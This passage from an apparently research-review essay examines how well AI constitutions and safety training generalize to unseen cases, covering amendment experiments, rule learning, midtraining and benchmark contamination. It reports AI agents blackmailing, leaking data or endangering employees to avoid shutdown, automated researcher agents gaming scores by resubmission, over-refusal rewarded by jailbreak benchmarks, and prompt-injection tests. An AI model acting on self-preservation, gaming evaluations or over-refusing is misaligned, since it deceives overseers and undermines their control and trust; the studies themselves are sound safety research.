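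Other human-written texts had mixed results on the science-fiction questions. One pass lowered the score of the Four Laws, Asimov's later version with an added law about protecting humanity as a whole, by 2.6 points. It lowered the score of nine principles adapted from Anthropic by 2.1 points and raised that of "Do what is best for humanity" by less than two points. The average effect of one pass across these three texts and the Three Laws is close to zero.

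Amendment helped model-generated constitutions more. Sermanet and colleagues highlight a list of 32 rules, derived from photographs, whose average ASIMOV score across the two conditions rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five passes. The normal score rose from 79.1% to 86.7% and the inverted score from 58.4% to 74.6%, so most of the improvement came in the inverted condition. The original list was also unusually weak, with a normal score below the 84.0% of a similar list of 64 rules, so part of the gain may be due to its low starting score.

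A list of 128 rules from the same source shows a smaller effect. Its score in the normal condition fell from 85.6% to 80.6% after one pass, then rose to 87.7% after ten, a net gain of 2.1 points. Over those ten passes, the list grew from about 12,500 characters to 298,000. Its score in the inverted condition rose by 17.5 points, from 63.4% to 80.9%. For generated lists, there is decent evidence that repeated amendment makes the text harder to subvert, but not much evidence that it improves ordinary judgment on new cases.

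The hospital reports are a tougher test of generalization because the generated rules came only from the photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% on them without a constitution and 94.7% with a list of six rules. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6% to 93.2% with the same list. Without a constitution, the models again answered the vaguer question. The unamended six-rule list did best of the constitutions that the researchers tried on both models. A 12-rule list that had gone through ten passes of amendment scored 92.3% with Gemini and 91.3% with GPT-4 Turbo.

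Switching the judge model could change scores about as much as revising the text. On the hospital reports, the Three Laws scored 87.6% when Gemini applied them and 92.0% when GPT-4 Turbo did, a difference of 4.4 points that is almost as large as the gain from the amendment.

Neither paper measures a generalization gap. The training questions have no human labels, so nobody can calculate how well a constitution handles the cases its rules came from.

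### Did a rule cross the split?

Sermanet and colleagues illustrate amendment with the rule "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." By the fifth pass, the model had identified self-defense as a possible excuse for hurting people and added that the robot must not defend itself if this poses any risk to a human.

The rule comes from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot uprising and one of the six validation works. The researchers state that they built constitutions only from training rules, yet they later describe the self-defense loophole as one "found in a constitution". The two statements are compatible if the rule served only as an illustration, or if the model also generated it from a training story. But if any scored constitution contained a rule from *R.U.R.*, it had an unfair advantage on questions such as whether a factory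 robot should attack its supervisor. Searching every scored constitution for rules from the six works would settle this.

Asimov wrote the Three Laws, so their results don't depend on the answer. But the laws first appeared in *Runaround*, which is also one of the validation works. One *Runaround* question includes all three laws and is about what a robot should do when two of them conflict. Another lists them in the wrong order, with self-preservation second and obedience third. This overlap affects the original and amended laws alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes their scores a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar cases.

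Splitting by work probably also left some case families in both the training and test sets. The instructions for listing works specifically called for Asimov's stories, so the training set likely contains other robots bound by the same laws. It also contains many science books about AI, some of which may discuss the paperclip-making machine from *Superintelligence*.

Contamination through the model is harder to avoid. Gemini had learned the stories well enough to write the questions, and it also applied the constitutions. Sermanet and colleagues removed the names and added actions that do not occur in the original stories, but they concede that the results may still not extend to new scenarios.

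Some of the verdicts are debatable too. The researchers examined one 128-rule constitution's 12 errors, which came from nine questions, and found several of its answers reasonable. In one question based on *R.U.R.*, scientists plan to dissect a robot that has developed a fear of death. All three raters accepted the robot's passive compliance, but the constitution ruled it out because its principles protect sentient beings. The researchers call this a complicated philosophical question. A rule author learns very little from counting it as an error, since the mismatch may only reflect different assumptions about whether robots matter morally.

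### Learning rules from labeled documents

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, separate the case sets more cleanly. Their system, Multi-Agent Constitution Learning, writes rules for finding private information in documents. They tested it on court judgments, medical case reports, and conversations about finance between users and AI assistants. In each field they split 192 documents into a revision set of 160, a selection set of 16 and a reserved set of 16.

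The constitution starts empty, and the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. Several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then improve the text in a loop:

1. An annotator applies the current rules to eight documents and lists the private phrases.
2. A program compares the list with the correct labels and picks out the phrases that the annotator missed or wrongly marked.
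3. A decision agent studies these errors and chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
4. Another agent drafts the new or edited rule.
5. The annotator repeats the same eight documents with the changed rules. If the score goes up, the change stays. Otherwise the system tries again a fixed number of times before giving up.
6. After every five batches, the system scores the current text on the selection set and remembers the best version so far.

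The paper runs three rounds through the 160 documents, then reports the score of the best version of the rules on the reserved set. The final constitutions have nine rules on average. Under one rule for court documents, the annotator marks specific dates connected with personal events such as births, but not vague references like "on a day in June".

This is close to the revision loop for principles, except that a program does the authors' work. The instructions also provide some protection against list patches. They limit the length of a rule and forbid quoting private text from the documents, so an agent can't just list the phrases it missed. This protection is imperfect, since two of the first three finance rules from the smallest model contain the same garbled example of a name and date, which looks as if it came from a document.

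Step 5 is a weak filter because the annotator's output is partly random, so the score can rise even if the new rule does nothing. If a useless change has an even chance of scoring higher on each try, it will get through about 94% of the time with three retries. The selection set has to catch these changes. Checking every five batches gives about 12 checks, and choosing the best of them will somewhat inflate the winner's score on the 16 selection documents.

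### What sixteen documents can show

Thareja and colleagues measure success with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of marked phrases that are private with the share of private phrases that the annotator finds. It is high only if both are high. They compared their system with two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPRO, which are programs that rewrite a model's instructions to improve its score. MIPRO proposes many versions of the instructions and selects among them. All three systems had the same computing budget. With the largest of three models, the results on the reserved documents were as follows. The last column gives the scores from a second table, for what appears to be the same setting.

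| Field | GEPA | MIPRO | Learned rules | Learned rules, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 50.1 | 44.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 and 72.2 |
| Finance | 28.8 | 26.8 | 45.5 | 48.5 and 48.5 |
| Medical reports | 16.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 16.2 and 16.3 |

The learned rules win eight of the nine comparisons in the first table, which covers three fields and three model sizes. On the medical reports in the second table, however, the largest model does no better with the learned rules than with the rival methods, and the medium-sized model's score falls from 20.1 to about 10, below both rivals. The smallest model's finance score also varies widely, from 30.1 in the first table to 17.4 and 13.8 in the second. Random variation on 16 documents may explain these differences, but the runs may also have used different constitutions.

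Such a small set can settle little, and the tables have no error bars. If a tester counts which of two texts does better on each document, one text must win by 13 to 3 to show a real difference, the same split that the audience patch would have needed against the old rule. The medical reports average 126 private phrases each and the finance conversations 24, but these large numbers help less than one might expect, because a rule that misreads one fiscal year will probably misread all the others in the same document.

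Sixteen hard cases with yes-or-no verdicts would be even less informative. A principle set that got 12 right would have a 95% interval from about 51% to 90%. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of 81%.

The learned rules' large advantage on court judgments and finance is more convincing because it appears in both tables. They lead GEPA by about 17 points in each field in the first table and by more in the second. This suggests that an automatic reviser can learn something general from 160 labeled documents when it writes separate rules. The results don't show how much of the system's success on those documents carries over to unseen ones, because only the test scores are reported.

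In a further experiment, Thareja and colleagues gave the annotator five similar labeled documents along with the rules, and the largest model's score on medical reports rose from 16.3 to 49.6. This suggests that the labels followed many conventions the rules had not captured. Rule authors may likewise find that a few well-chosen examples help a model more than another paragraph of explanation, as long as none of the examples comes from the reserved set.

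In another variant, the researchers trained the agents on medical and finance examples and then tested them on court judgments, where the smallest model's score rose from 36.0 to 59.0. Because they trained the annotator as well as the agents that write the rules, the score could have risen because the annotator read the rules better, not because the rules improved.

### Private phrases and moral judgment

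Finding private phrases is a useful test of rule writing, but it is not moral judgment. The labels record what the dataset's builders decided to count as private, which in the medical reports is more than half of the text. Under one learned rule, the annotator marks specific types of heart failure when they appear in a patient's history. An annotator can follow that rule perfectly without considering whether anyone would be harmed.

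In the confidentiality cases, the right answer depends on who will read a fact and why, but these datasets label a phrase as private or not regardless of the reader. The audience patch would therefore not help here, while a long list of phrase types might do very well. A method that learns good labeling rules may still fail to find the kind of reason that decides a hard case.

Thareja and colleagues also assume that their score is reliable, and warn that if it isn't, their system may learn rules that improve the score without improving the work.

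### Preferences and legal interpretation

An earlier project, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), came closer to value judgments. It started with people's choices between pairs of AI answers. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, and the researchers reduced these to a short list. They then tested how well a model given only this list could reproduce people's choices, including choices not used to write it.

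This is a held-out test, and it needs no panel to settle verdicts because the choices already exist. But a preference is a weaker standard than a verdict. If people tend to choose longer answers, a principle that favors length will do well on both old and new pairs, and a shared bias will be counted as success. The method also creates a list of principles from scratch, so we can't tell from its score on new pairs whether revising an existing text would help.

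In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues revised ambiguous rules so that different model interpreters would reach the same judgment more often, borrowing from how lawmakers and courts handle unclear statutes. Their measure is consistency, so it would have the same limit as Berlin and Swanda's measure of disagreement, even on entirely new scenarios.

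### Gaps in prompt optimization

The closest thing to a measured generalization gap for written instructions comes from prompt optimization. In results from 2026, optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples, which guided the optimization, but only 5.2 points on test examples, which did not. About a third of the apparent improvement disappeared on the test examples, but the rest remained, so fitting a text to known examples can evidently still improve its performance on new ones.

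A second result from the same year shows how small development sets can mislead. Two prompts tied on 24 development examples but were 8.3 points apart on 120 unseen ones, a difference of ten examples. The tie is not surprising, because a true lead of 8.3 points would put the better prompt ahead by only two examples out of 24, on average. If the prompts gave different results on 16% of examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 8 points on the small set and 3.6 on the large one. A team comparing two drafts of a principle on two dozen hard cases would have the same difficulty detecting a difference of this size.

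Prompt optimization resembles revising principles. In both, the reviser studies failures, edits a plain-language text, and judges the edit by how well a model then performs. The reviser may also try many versions on a small set of cases and end up with something like the list patch.

The tasks differ in ways that could make the gap for principles either larger or smaller. Optimizers usually work with examples that have clear answers and come from the same source as the test examples. Hard cases tend to come from complaints and incidents, and next year's complaints may be about a product that doesn't exist yet, so principles could lose more than a third of their gains. But human authors try far fewer versions than a program does, and they often have reasons for a rule that don't depend on the cases they are working from.

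## Experiments: models trained on principles and tested in unseen situations

Developers usually want a model to act on its principles even when it isn't shown the text of them. They try to achieve this by training the model, which changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. The model then learns the principles from examples that somebody has to write, and these examples can be flawed even when the text of the principles is sound.

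### Training on near-copies of the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encountered this problem with *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent does something clearly unethical to protect itself or its goals. In one test scenario, an agent with access to company email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misconduct rate of 22% across three such tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

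The researchers first trained the model on near-copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which, as in the test, an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, totaling 30 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but misconduct fell only to 15%.

Better answers to the same kind of scenario helped much more. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system and declines in a single sentence, with little explanation. To get fuller reasoning, the researchers gave the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its doubts. They removed these instructions before training. The best version of the instructions cut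 misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues then built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on what automated defenses may do without human approval. Claude suggests ways to speed up approvals but leaves it to the people responsible for the grid to set the limit.

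Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on near-copies had not reduced misconduct on that kind of assessment.

The advice data differed from the near-copies in preparation as well as subject. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as before any training. Both versions used the same constitution, so a developer who had seen only the 19% result might have wrongly blamed the principles and rewritten them.

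The three tests were unseen only in a limited sense. Both models used in the study had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have read about them. But the researchers used the tests to compare many versions of the training data, so the tests served as a selection set. They also gave the model that wrote the advice scenarios a summary of the behavior that worried them. Choosing a version that scored well by luck is very unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points, but the final 1% may slightly understate the true rate.

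### How near-copies hide a fault

Suppose a model puts its own goals above legitimate oversight 20% of the time in each of ten kinds of situation, and the test covers three of them. Training on copies of those three might reduce the rate there to 1% and change nothing elsewhere. The test result would then be 1%, while the average over all ten would be 14.3%, and the developer would no longer have a high test result as a warning.

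This is the list patch again, but with training examples instead of written exceptions. Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on near-copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

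Kutasov and colleagues consider near-copies a sensible remedy for narrow problems, such as a model's weakness to one particular trick. A test for such a problem covers nearly all of it, so fixing the model's behavior on the test fixes most of the problem.

### Identical fine-tuning, different specifications

*Teaching Claude Why* compares training methods under one constitution. To learn about the principles themselves, researchers have to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this with a deliberately trivial example. It uses two specifications that prescribe the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justifies them by affordability and the other by loyalty to American culture.

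They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, each on synthetic documents discussing one of the specifications. This stage, which they call *midtraining*, comes after a model's general training and before *fine-tuning* on examples of the desired behavior. After midtraining, they fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations about cheese.

In unrelated domains, the first model preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker in models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations, so both the documents and the examples contributed to it.

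The cheese conversations serve as a revision set. Both specifications fit them perfectly, so only unseen cases can distinguish the two. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference in behavior must come from the specifications and the documents about them. The experiment shows that the reason given for a rule affects behavior elsewhere, but it doesn't show which reason is better, because it includes no verdicts on whether a model ought to prefer cheap art.

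Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment. They fine-tuned the models on conversations with one question and one answer, then tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The agents could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

| Model | No alignment training | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
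|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage depends on the amount of data. When the researchers increased the fine-tuning set to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without midtraining if the examples included reasoning, so the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods.

A further experiment compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed subrules instead and was as long as the second. With equal amounts of training data, both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This supports stating a reason, as the audience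 patch did, but also suggests that detailed clauses can generalize better than the list patch did.

### Removing a whole safety category

The email test differs from the training conversations in many ways, so it is hard to say how far the models had to generalize. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled this by removing a category of harm from the training data. They wrote four constitutions, based respectively on consequences, duty, virtue and subordination to humans. They started with a version of the small model Mistral 7B that had learned only to be helpful, and for each constitution they trained a separate copy on answers revised to fit it.

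For each constitution, one model was trained on 500 harmful requests of all kinds. Another was trained on 500 requests about harassment and bullying, after two judge models had screened out anything chemical or biological. Every model was also trained on 500 ordinary helpful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 240 test prompts, 42 of them about chemical or biological matters.

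| Constitution | Broad training, all prompts | Broad training, chemical and biological | Harassment only, all prompts | Harassment only, chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 44.3 |
| Duty | 6.3 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| Consequences | 7.8 | 13.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 |
| Subordination | 15.8 | 10.5 | 35.8 | 44.3 |

Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses to 97.6% of the chemical and biological prompts. Learning to refuse harassment more than halved this rate, but the resulting models still did far worse than models trained on the chemical and biological category. Both groups answered the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain the gap.

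The ranking of the constitutions also changed. On chemical and biological prompts, the constitution based on consequences did worst after broad training and best when that category was left out of training. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test how well a constitution works on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. That seems right, although the evidence for this reversal is weak. The consequence-based constitution's 12.4-point lead over the virtue constitution amounts to about five of the 42 prompts. The paper's significance tests also treat five answers to one prompt as five independent results.

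A category's name doesn't reliably show how much it differs from the training data. Models trained only on requests about illegal activities gave harmful responses to between 4.8% and 14.3% of the chemical and biological prompts, about the same as models given broad training. The researchers had removed misinformation from the broad training set, but not chemical or biological requests. One of their examples of a chemical or biological request is a question about where to buy party drugs, which would fit just as well under illegal activities.

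There is stronger evidence that the models absorbed something specific to each text. The researchers asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. The harassment-only model trained on consequences sided with utilitarianism on 84% of the relevant items and with duty-based ethics on 32%. For the model trained on duty, the figures were 35% and 96%. The two models' training data contained the same requests and differed only in the answers.

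### Holding out the principles

The researchers in all these experiments held out situations, but in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out principles. They collected short principles that people had suggested for AI, such as "generate responses that are friendly", and randomly assigned 125 to training, 16 to validation and 16 to the final test.

During training, a model received 8 to 15 principles with each prompt. It learned to draft an answer, criticize the draft against the principles, and revise it. It was trained first on worked examples and then by *reinforcement learning*, with a reward when a judge model preferred the revision to the draft. The aim was to teach it to follow any principles it receives, including ones not used in training.

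Bell and colleagues trained five models this way and had a different judge model compare the answers under the held-out principles. The trained models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with their untrained versions, which had the same principles in their prompts. They won between 66.8% and 86.9% of comparisons with untrained versions that were also instructed to criticize and revise their answers.

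The random split makes this a fairly mild test, because if two people suggested nearly the same principle, one version may have gone into training and the other into the test. The models did worse in medicine and finance, where both the principles and the prompts were new to them. For example, Qwen's win rate against the version instructed to revise fell from 82.2% to 57.2% in finance. Mistral won only 51.5% of its finance comparisons against simple prompting, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

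The judge model may have slightly overstated the trained model's advantage. In a check with 162 human annotators, the majority preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of comparisons, against 91.3% for the judge. The trained models' answers were also about twice as long as those of the versions told to revise, though limiting the comparison to shorter answers changed the win rates little. More fundamentally, an answer can win while still breaking a principle, so Bell and colleagues counted serious violations separately. They found fewer for all five models than with simple prompting.

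This method tests how well a model applies a rule, not how good the rule is. But if a model applied unfamiliar rules well, people writing a principle could give it two drafts in turn and compare the results without retraining.

### Tests hidden from automated researchers

AI agents can now search for training methods, and they try far more versions than human researchers would, which makes hidden tests more important. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude agents ten problems to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. The agents' goal was to score well on public tests, or *benchmarks*, rather than to meet a written constitution, so the study is mainly evidence about testing.

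For each problem, the agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks and received scores on them, but never saw the test questions. The researchers hid another benchmark completely and used the operating system to block access to its data. On all ten problems, the method with the best score on the named benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they call it a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another through conversations of several turns. They had not used its results to select anything. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

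The clearest gap appeared when the researchers gave one team a single benchmark and asked it to make a model resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes. Each score below is the share of the possible improvement, from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, that the winning method achieved.

| Benchmark | Role | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
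| Open Prompt Injection | Guided the search | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

The generalization gap is therefore about 83 points, 69 points or 1.5 points, depending on the unseen benchmark. A team that had held out only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalized almost perfectly. Tests of principles may also overstate generalization if all the held-out cases come from one source.

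Repeating the experiment with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, gave a similar result. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and none of their winning methods meaningfully improved the average score on three unseen benchmarks. The experiment also exposed a fault in the benchmarks, which reward refusal. On one of them, methods the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests covered 95.2% of the distance, compared with 43.1% for methods they accepted.

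Even with several benchmarks, the later part of the search may have achieved little. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each problem and caution that the gains may have continued too slowly for such a small comparison to detect.

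Agents still need monitoring when the tests are hidden. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The tests also cannot cover every failure. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that some failures may be too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark for them.

### Unseen in what way, and by whom

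These studies all report success on something unseen, but they hold out different things. The confidentiality rule can illustrate the main levels.

| Held out | Training includes | Test | A good score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A pregnant user's message about changing restaurants | A pregnant user's message about skipping a hike | The model has not just memorized one answer |
| Category | Medical facts | Debts | The model has learned something that applies beyond medicine |
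| Domain | Advice on what to write in emails | An agent that books travel and decides which passenger details to send | The behavior carries over to a new kind of work |
| Principle | Rules about honesty and tone | The confidentiality rule, supplied only in the prompt | The model can apply an unfamiliar rule |

These levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty, since a new principle such as "be polite" may be easier for a model to follow than a familiar principle in a new domain. Chen and colleagues add that the hidden test should involve the same underlying mechanism as the training. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, because a remedy for one may not help with the other. If the test involves an unrelated mechanism, a failure shows little about whether the model learned the intended lesson.

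What a team should hold out depends on the decision it is making. It can hold out whole case families from the same source to test whether a reworded rule will handle next month's complaints. It should hold out a domain before launching an agent with access to email.

A case can also be new to the model but familiar to the people who wrote its principles. The specification that Li and colleagues used against agentic misalignment discusses fear of termination and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Its writers clearly had this kind of failure in mind, and the model learned the specification from the midtraining documents, so mainly the agentic setting was new to it. The result is good evidence that the training carried over to agentic work, but much weaker evidence that the same people could write principles for a problem they had not anticipated. Testing that would require withholding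 the cases from the writers as well as from the training data.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a team trains a model on the audience patch, and the model then tells the football club about the user's debts. The fault could lie in the patch's wording, the training, or the verdict on the model's response, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

A pass can be just as hard to interpret. When Bell and colleagues gave their models a harmful constitution, the models still complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time because their earlier safety training protected them. That is reassuring for users, but it means that a model's good behavior doesn't prove that the principles it was given are good. A model may also pass because it recognizes that it is being tested.

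To separate the causes, the team can put each failed case through four checks, along with a similar number of passed cases:

1. A new panel settles the verdict without seeing the principles or the earlier answer.
2. Human readers who do not know the verdict apply the text to the case.
3. The model as it was before training on the principles answers with the text in its prompt.
4. The trained model answers without the text.

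| New panel | Human readers | Untrained model with text | Trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects verdict | Any result | Any result | Wrong | Bad test |
| Confirms verdict | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Bad principle |
| Confirms verdict | Right | Right | Wrong | Bad training |
| Confirms verdict | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model has trouble applying the text |
| Confirms verdict | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Other training hides a bad principle |

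A "wrong" answer here is one that differs from the original verdict. One case is weak evidence because a model's answers vary, so the team should look for patterns across case families. The team can also ask the trained model about its principles. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model that can describe a principle accurately but does not apply it to itself probably has a training problem.

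These checks locate faults in one version. To find out whether a revision helped, the team should train models on both texts, using at least two training methods, and score them all on the same reserved cases. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Training method | List patch | Audience patch |
|---|---|---|
| Short examples of good behavior | 61% | 63% |
| Examples with reasons, plus documents about the text | 66% | 84% |

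With only the first method, the team would probably have concluded that the audience patch was hardly worth adopting. The second method revealed an 18-point advantage that the first had not. If both texts had done badly with both methods, the team would have had to return to the four checks, because the fault could still have been in the principles, the training or the test.

Each combination of text and training method needs several training runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. If the scores of such models have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the choice of cases adds further uncertainty. Testing two texts with two methods, at four runs per combination, requires 16 models. A developer could do this more easily with small models, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic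 evidence on how the effects of their methods change with scale, so the preferred combination would need another test on the model that people will use.

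## Observation: how far reused and leaked test sets mislead

In the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled who saw which cases. By contrast, developers test on public benchmarks for years and train new models on web pages that may contain the questions. The history of these benchmarks is the best available guide to how long a reserved set will remain useful, although nearly all of them consist of factual questions, photographs or programming tasks rather than moral cases.

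### Retro-holdouts

The obvious way to check a public benchmark is to compare scores on it with scores on similar unpublished questions, but most benchmark makers kept none back. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, therefore wrote some afterwards and called the result a *retro-holdout*. They worked on the "misconceptions" category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular false belief. They modelled each new question on a randomly drawn original. They wrote all the questions without language models, because these might have biased the new set.

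A lower score on the new questions means little if they are harder, so the new set had to pass four tests. A significant difference at the 5% level on any of them would have disqualified it.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out answer both sets | Differences of 1.2 to 3.3 points, none significant |
| Meaning | A program measures how similar the questions are in meaning and compares the two sets | No significant difference |
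| Machine recognition | BERT, a small language model, learns to tell old questions from new | 53.7% right, against 50% by chance |
| Human recognition | People see two old questions and one new one, and pick out the new one | 31.3% right, against 33.3% by chance |

The difficulty test is the most important. Models that predate the benchmark cannot have learned from it, so any difference in their scores must come from the questions. But the margin of error was 2.8 points for one of the three old models and more than 7 for the other two, so the new questions could be a few points harder. All three models are also weak by later standards, and question sets that are equally hard for them may not be equally hard for a better model.

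Haimes and colleagues then compared twenty newer models on the two sets. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. A slight difference in difficulty probably can't explain gaps this large. These models are now outdated, and the new set cannot test their successors in the same way because parts of it went online in January 2024.

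The comparison measures the inflation but does not show what caused it. Other researchers had hidden one of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in word for word. GPT-3.5 succeeded 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 15%. Their scores were inflated in the reverse order, with GPT-3.5's the most and Mistral's the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer should not assume that the model with the clearest signs of memorization also has the most inflated score.

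Haimes and colleagues could imitate only part of TruthfulQA. Its makers had tested many of their draft questions on a version of GPT-3 and removed those it answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can apply the same filter to new questions. A team that collects hard cases by looking for failures of its current model will have the same problem once it retires that model, unless it sets aside some of the cases at the start.

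### Repeats on newer models

Few people have repeated the full procedure, but several have compared old questions with new or altered ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reruns MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks and updates the solutions to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are about as large as the inflation on TruthfulQA, but they are weaker evidence because nobody has shown, using a model that predates the original tasks, that the altered ones are equally hard.

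Other models' scores can partly make up for the missing check on difficulty. *IGenBench* (2026), a test of how reliably image generators draw infographics, includes a comparison with 100 infographics published after the models' release. Most models scored about the same on both sets, with an average change of only 0.7%, so the new examples were evidently not much harder. But GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.52 to 0.29. Difficulty does not easily explain that drop, and leaked examples are a plausible cause.

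Comparing scores on material from before and after a model's training cutoff can also miss contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) used the same scientific papers to make cloze questions, where the model fills a gap in the original wording, and multi-step questions written by a language model. Models mostly did worse on cloze questions about papers published after their training data ended, but not on the model-written questions. A team that has a language model turn old, published complaints into "fresh" confidentiality cases might therefore see no drop even if the tested model had memorized the complaints. On the other hand, a drop on cloze questions may show only that the model remembers sentences, which doesn't help evaluate a set of principles.

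New questions at least seem harder for models to recall. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were asked to guess missing parts of test items. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on items from existing benchmarks.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

The best-known studies of reuse were more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two photograph collections that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and tested existing classifiers on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

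These drops look like those on TruthfulQA, but they seem to have a different cause. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been reused for years. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old test photographs, later classifiers would have improved less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, they improved more on the new ones, and the ranking of classifiers stayed nearly the same.

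Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a reason for the extra difficulty. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old by how often paid workers agreed with the label. Their estimates of this agreement were noisy, so some harder photographs got in. When Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful attempt to copy a test set can produce a large false alarm, which is a good argument for the difficulty test in the retro-holdout method.

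Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison because it splits the test data in advance. Participants see their score on one part after every submission, but the final ranking depends on another part that they cannot query. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had submitted repeatedly.

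### Why moral cases may have less protection

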